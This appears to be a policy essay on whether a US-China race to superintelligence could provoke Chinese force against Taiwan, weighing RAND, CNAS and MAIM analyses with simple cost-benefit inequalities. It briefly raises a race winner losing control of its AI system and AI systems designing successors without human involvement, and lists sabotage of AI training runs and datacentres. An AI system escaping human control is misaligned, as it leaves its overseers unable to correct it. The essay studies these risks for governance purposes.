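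### Whether the race is an American idea

Some critics think the race is mainly an American idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer version of the argument, which holds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States, and that many who talk of a Chinese threat stand to gain from the investment and lighter regulation such talk encourages.

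*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts that a race between the United States and China has begun, and documents how much Americans talk about one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first.

The Chinese record up to 2025 largely supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the state. It supports his view of the companies less well, since Alibaba and Zhipu now describe goals much like those of their American rivals. Even if China is not sprinting toward AGI, Taiwan could still be in danger if Beijing believes the United States is. The commission's recommendation is public, and Chinese officials could read it as evidence of an American sprint.

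One critique of Aschenbrenner concerns securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival and thereby licensing exceptional measures. Scholars who use the term hold that the presentation matters as well as the physical harm. For example, nobody would expect a country to bomb a power station just across its border because pollution from it killed ten of the country's people a year, but if a missile fired from the same place killed five, bombing the launch site would become a real possibility.

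Critics of *Situational Awareness* say it turns AI into a threat to the nation rather than to all of humanity. Aschenbrenner tells Americans that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win, and the critics count 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". They rely on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers handled threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that collective action tended to fail when governments came to see the issue as one of national survival. If Washington adopts Aschenbrenner's view, Beijing has more reason to fear American AI, and the contest he describes becomes more likely.

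Aschenbrenner in effect answers that the technology will alarm Beijing whatever anyone writes about it. The chronology partly supports him, because the export controls began in 2022, two years before his essay. An article on the website of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance traces the pressure on Chinese technology back to the first Trump administration, and in it the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong argues that three successive administrations have treated China as America's main strategic competitor in AI. One essay can have added only a little to that. But the critics argue that the same capabilities can lead to different policies, which can be true even if the essay did not start the rivalry. The *Qiushi* warning fits their argument, since the magazine described a threat to humanity rather than to China.

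In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make it dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, an American sprint threatens China's survival, so China has a strong reason to stop it before it succeeds. The winner might also lose control of the system, or gain such concentrated power that its own democracy fails.

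They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only for fear that the other will. Let *a* be the value to one country of mutual restraint, *b* of racing alone, *c* of both racing and *d* of holding back while the other races, with *a* > *b* and *c* > *d*. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

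*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)].

If mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone 3, both racing 2 and holding back alone 0, the country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The worse it is to fall behind, the surer it needs to be. Someone can therefore accept the model and still favour racing, by arguing that neither government could check what the other was doing. The argument also depends on Beijing already believing that AI will be decisive, which the public record does not show.

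Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage from AI is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level. But they think the mere appearance of such an advantage could provoke a preventive war. They propose that the United States reduce this risk, without giving up powerful AI, by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example through public commitments or limits built into the systems.

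They see two obstacles. A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may expect little harm from breaking it once it has overwhelming power, and the officials who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. Partial reassurance could still be enough while Beijing is unsure that decisive AI is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it against China. Each sign that America is pulling far ahead would weaken the first two doubts, so reassurance would depend more on Beijing's doubt that America would use the AI against China.

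## Whether Beijing would choose force over its other options

A government that expected to lose a decisive race might still decide not to fight. To choose force, it would have to believe that an attack was likely to work and that no option with smaller risks and losses would do almost as well. Much of the research on such decisions concerns rising powers and states that were building nuclear weapons.

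Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to AGI for RAND. They identify four variables that affect whether leaders attack:

- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different kinds of attack would work
- what each kind would cost
- whether conflict with the rival, or intolerable demands from it, looks inevitable anyway

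In *Import AI 430*, Clark quotes the conclusion that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if the change is fast and the first country to get there keeps its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, keeps both findings. In the more likely case, the attacker already has AGI, and on current trends that country would be the United States. One plausible reason for the difference is that a country with AGI knows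 what its AI can do and may expect it to make a war easier, whereas a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

Neither finding is specific to Taiwan, which is more exposed than the general case in one respect. The study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant datacentres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. TSMC's main factories are such sites, and they are within easy range of Chinese missiles.

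### When force would pay

Beijing's choice can be written as an inequality. Force pays only if

*d* × *L* > *C*

where *d* is the amount by which an attack would reduce the chance of a decisive American lead, *L* is the loss China would suffer from such a lead, and *C* is the expected cost of the war. If an attack would reduce that chance by ten percentage points, *d* is 0.1, and *L* has to be more than ten times *C*.

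Someone who expects an attack can reply that *L* is enormous, because an American monopoly could end Communist Party rule. But a war could end it too, through defeat, economic collapse or a nuclear exchange. Let *q* be the chance that the war itself brings a loss as bad as *L*, and let *W* be all its other costs. Then *C* = *W* + *q* × *L*, and the condition becomes

(*d* − *q*) × *L* > *W*.

With *d* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.05, *L* must be more than twenty times *W* for force to be worthwhile. If *q* is as large as *d*, it never is, however bad the American lead would be. Burdette and Demelash similarly argue, in a passage Clark quotes, that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought force would save them without starting a general war that could bring the same fate.

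Using force would also do heavy damage to China's economy, and an invasion could fail. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 16.7% in its first year and that a blockade would cut it by 8.9%, more than twice the American loss in each case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for a 2023 report. The invasion failed in most of the runs, with heavy losses on all sides.

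The size of *L* depends partly on whether AGI could overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that it could not. He thinks that if China deploys its nuclear forces properly, it will remain extremely difficult to invade and can answer coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives two reasons to doubt this. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads intact.

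Fearon's argument is more convincing, at least for the early years of such systems, because the attacker would need near-perfect success in an operation it could never fully rehearse. But Beijing would act on its own estimate of *L*. In another chapter of the same volume, RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual progress.

The value of *d* depends on when Beijing acts. Because installed chips keep running, cutting off new chips would slow American AI most if it happened early, when Beijing would have little evidence that a decisive lead was coming. In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller finds that uncertainty can make the pressure to act especially strong, but can also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot judge how large or near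 the danger is.

### What force adds to cheaper means

Beijing could try theft, sabotage and bargaining instead of war. Suppose the chance of a decisive American lead is 40%, and an attack on Taiwan would reduce it to 30%. If the alternatives would together reduce it to 33%, war lowers it by only three more percentage points. To justify war, *L* then has to be more than 33 times the extra harm from war, and a 3% chance that war would bring a disaster as bad as a decisive American lead is enough to rule it out. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a decent alternative weakens the case for force.

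Stealing model weights is the most obvious alternative to force. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and then put it to better use. Attacking American AI would undermine that strategy by delaying the research China meant to copy. But Delaney points out that China might lack the compute to compete even with identical models. China would also need to keep stealing as newer models appeared.

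Sabotage would directly slow the country leading the AI race. Delaney lists actions China might take against American AI, including cyberattacks, covert damage to datacentres, assassinations, missile strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. He expects the more severe actions to be much less likely. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if only the United States has superintelligence, and a 60% chance that it would then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, so the chance of both is 42%. He also gives a 60% chance that Washington would then back down, which brings the probability of the whole sequence to about 25%.

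These are one researcher's judgements, and the 70% looks high given what Chinese leaders have said so far, although Delaney expects their awareness to grow. More important for Taiwan, his list includes neither a blockade of the island nor a strike on its factories, so the 42% is an estimate of the chance of effective sabotage, not of war over Taiwan.

China can also restrict America's supplies without using force. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking equipment and many weapons. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls with special scrutiny for rare earths destined for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which Beijing suspended the new controls for a year, while Washington suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions and lowered some tariffs. Such controls become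 less effective with use because they encourage other countries to develop their own supplies. But Beijing obtained concessions within a month, and it could reverse the controls at will, unlike the bombing of a factory.

Making more chips at home would not slow the United States, and Chinese factories are years from matching TSMC's output. But more domestic production would leave China less exposed in any later war, which gives Beijing a reason to wait even if it expects to fight eventually.

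A negotiated limit on AI would offer China more than any of these if Washington kept to it. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI.

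A blockade would damage several of these options. It would probably end the talks and cut off much of China's supply of smuggled chips, and it would give American labs a strong reason to tighten their security. Beijing could try most of the alternatives first and still attack later, but it could not easily go back to them after starting a war.

### Where Taiwan falls on the MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a similar range of actions as a ladder within its deterrence regime, MAIM. The first rung is espionage, which helps a state decide what to target. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with models or chips and hackers quietly spoil training runs. Next are open cyberattacks, for example on a datacentre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Physical attacks on datacentres follow, though Hendrycks and his colleagues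 think these are probably unnecessary. At the top are wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

Beijing could attack Taiwan's factories at several of these levels. An engineer secretly ruining wafers at TSMC would be covert sabotage. A missile strike on the same factory would be at least as severe as a strike on a datacentre and could bring the United States into a war. A blockade belongs at the top level, because stopping chip shipments this way would also threaten the food and fuel supplies of 23 million people.

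In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to MAIM soon after its publication, and Mazarr has since restated their main points. They argued that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In their view, intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a country that stops its AI programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is destroyed.

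Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early attacks anyway. They argue that MAIM would reduce the risk through agreed inspections, discussion of red lines and small acts of sabotage that give warning of larger ones. They do name a threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. They say that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

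The reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does much less to show that governments could read each other's signals correctly. That problem would be unusually severe over Taiwan, because Chinese forces already put pressure on the island over sovereignty. If Beijing began a quarantine to protest against an American training run, Washington would probably see it as the start of an attempt to take Taiwan and respond accordingly.

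Taiwan is a more tempting target than the critics' first objection implies. China cannot destroy America's datacentres with conventional missiles, but the factories that supply their chips are few and close to its coast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. However, their threshold for an attack is the start of a recursion, which would run on chips that developers already had, so a cut-off that began then would come too late to do much. To use Taiwan effectively, Beijing would have to attack well before America crossed that threshold.

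Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. By the same reasoning, China is less likely to attack because it has a strong AI industry and a good chance of stealing models.

### Datacentres as targets

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon datacentres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The attacks made bombing computing infrastructure less novel, but Iran was already at war and was striking valuable American property within its reach, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

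The best-known recent proposal for a preventive strike is aimed at China. It appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, by former White House official Jacob Stokes, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026. The summary recommends a planning exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. The full report includes military strikes on Chinese datacentres among the options to consider, possibly before China has AGI. At an event in early September, Stokes repeated that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify such measures. The claim that he made the proposal in September comes from news reports of that event.

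He asked for plans in case China made a surprise breakthrough, and he has no authority to order an attack. The proposal nonetheless fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a leader might attack to keep its position. It could also affect the last of their four variables, because Chinese officials who read that prominent Americans want plans to bomb their datacentres may come to see conflict as inevitable, and so think they have less to lose by starting one.

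### Beijing's other reasons to fight or wait

The inequality so far omits what Beijing would gain from a successful war besides slowing American AI. The main such gain is unification, the Communist Party's chief reason for wanting Taiwan. If *B* is the expected value of these other gains, force is worthwhile when *d* × *L* + *B* > *C*. Chinese leaders have not attacked, so they presumably think *B* is smaller than *C*. But if *B* were 90% of *C* and *d* were 0.1, force would be worthwhile once *L* exceeded *C*, rather than ten times *C*. AI alone is therefore a weak reason to start a war, but it could lead Beijing to start one it had almost decided on.

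Public intelligence does not suggest that Beijing is close to using force. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A month earlier, Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, gave the same date for China's preparations when he proposed $40 billion in extra defence spending. Both statements are about readiness, not intent. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders did not then plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. They also said that Chinese officials see a landing as very difficult and at high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

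Xi has also removed much of his high command. In January 2026 investigators opened a case against Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, leaving Xi and only one other active member on a Central Military Commission that began with seven. New commanders need time to prepare an operation as complicated as an invasion. The purges could also make a mistake more likely if the remaining officers are afraid to tell Xi that a war might go badly.

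Beijing can keep up the pressure without a war. Richards (2025), in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists*, describes a steady campaign of naval manoeuvres and near-daily flights into Taiwan's air defence zone. Since June 2024, Chinese coast guard rules have authorised crews to detain "trespassers" in disputed waters. A quarantine could grow out of these practices with little warning. It would harm China much less than an invasion would, but it would also do less to cut off the supply of chips.

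Chips can give Beijing a motive for force that has nothing to do with AGI. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* recounts that in May 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist associated with a think tank under China's planning agency, publicly argued that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Chen was writing six months before the release of ChatGPT and wanted to protect China's economy from being cut off. The same fear could lead to a crisis even if nobody expected superintelligence.

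A war might also begin before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, a possibility raised in the title of the forum post on Taiwan and AI timelines. Mueller notes that during such a war, either power might attack the other's AI industry to coerce its rival or weaken its rival's army and economy. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.
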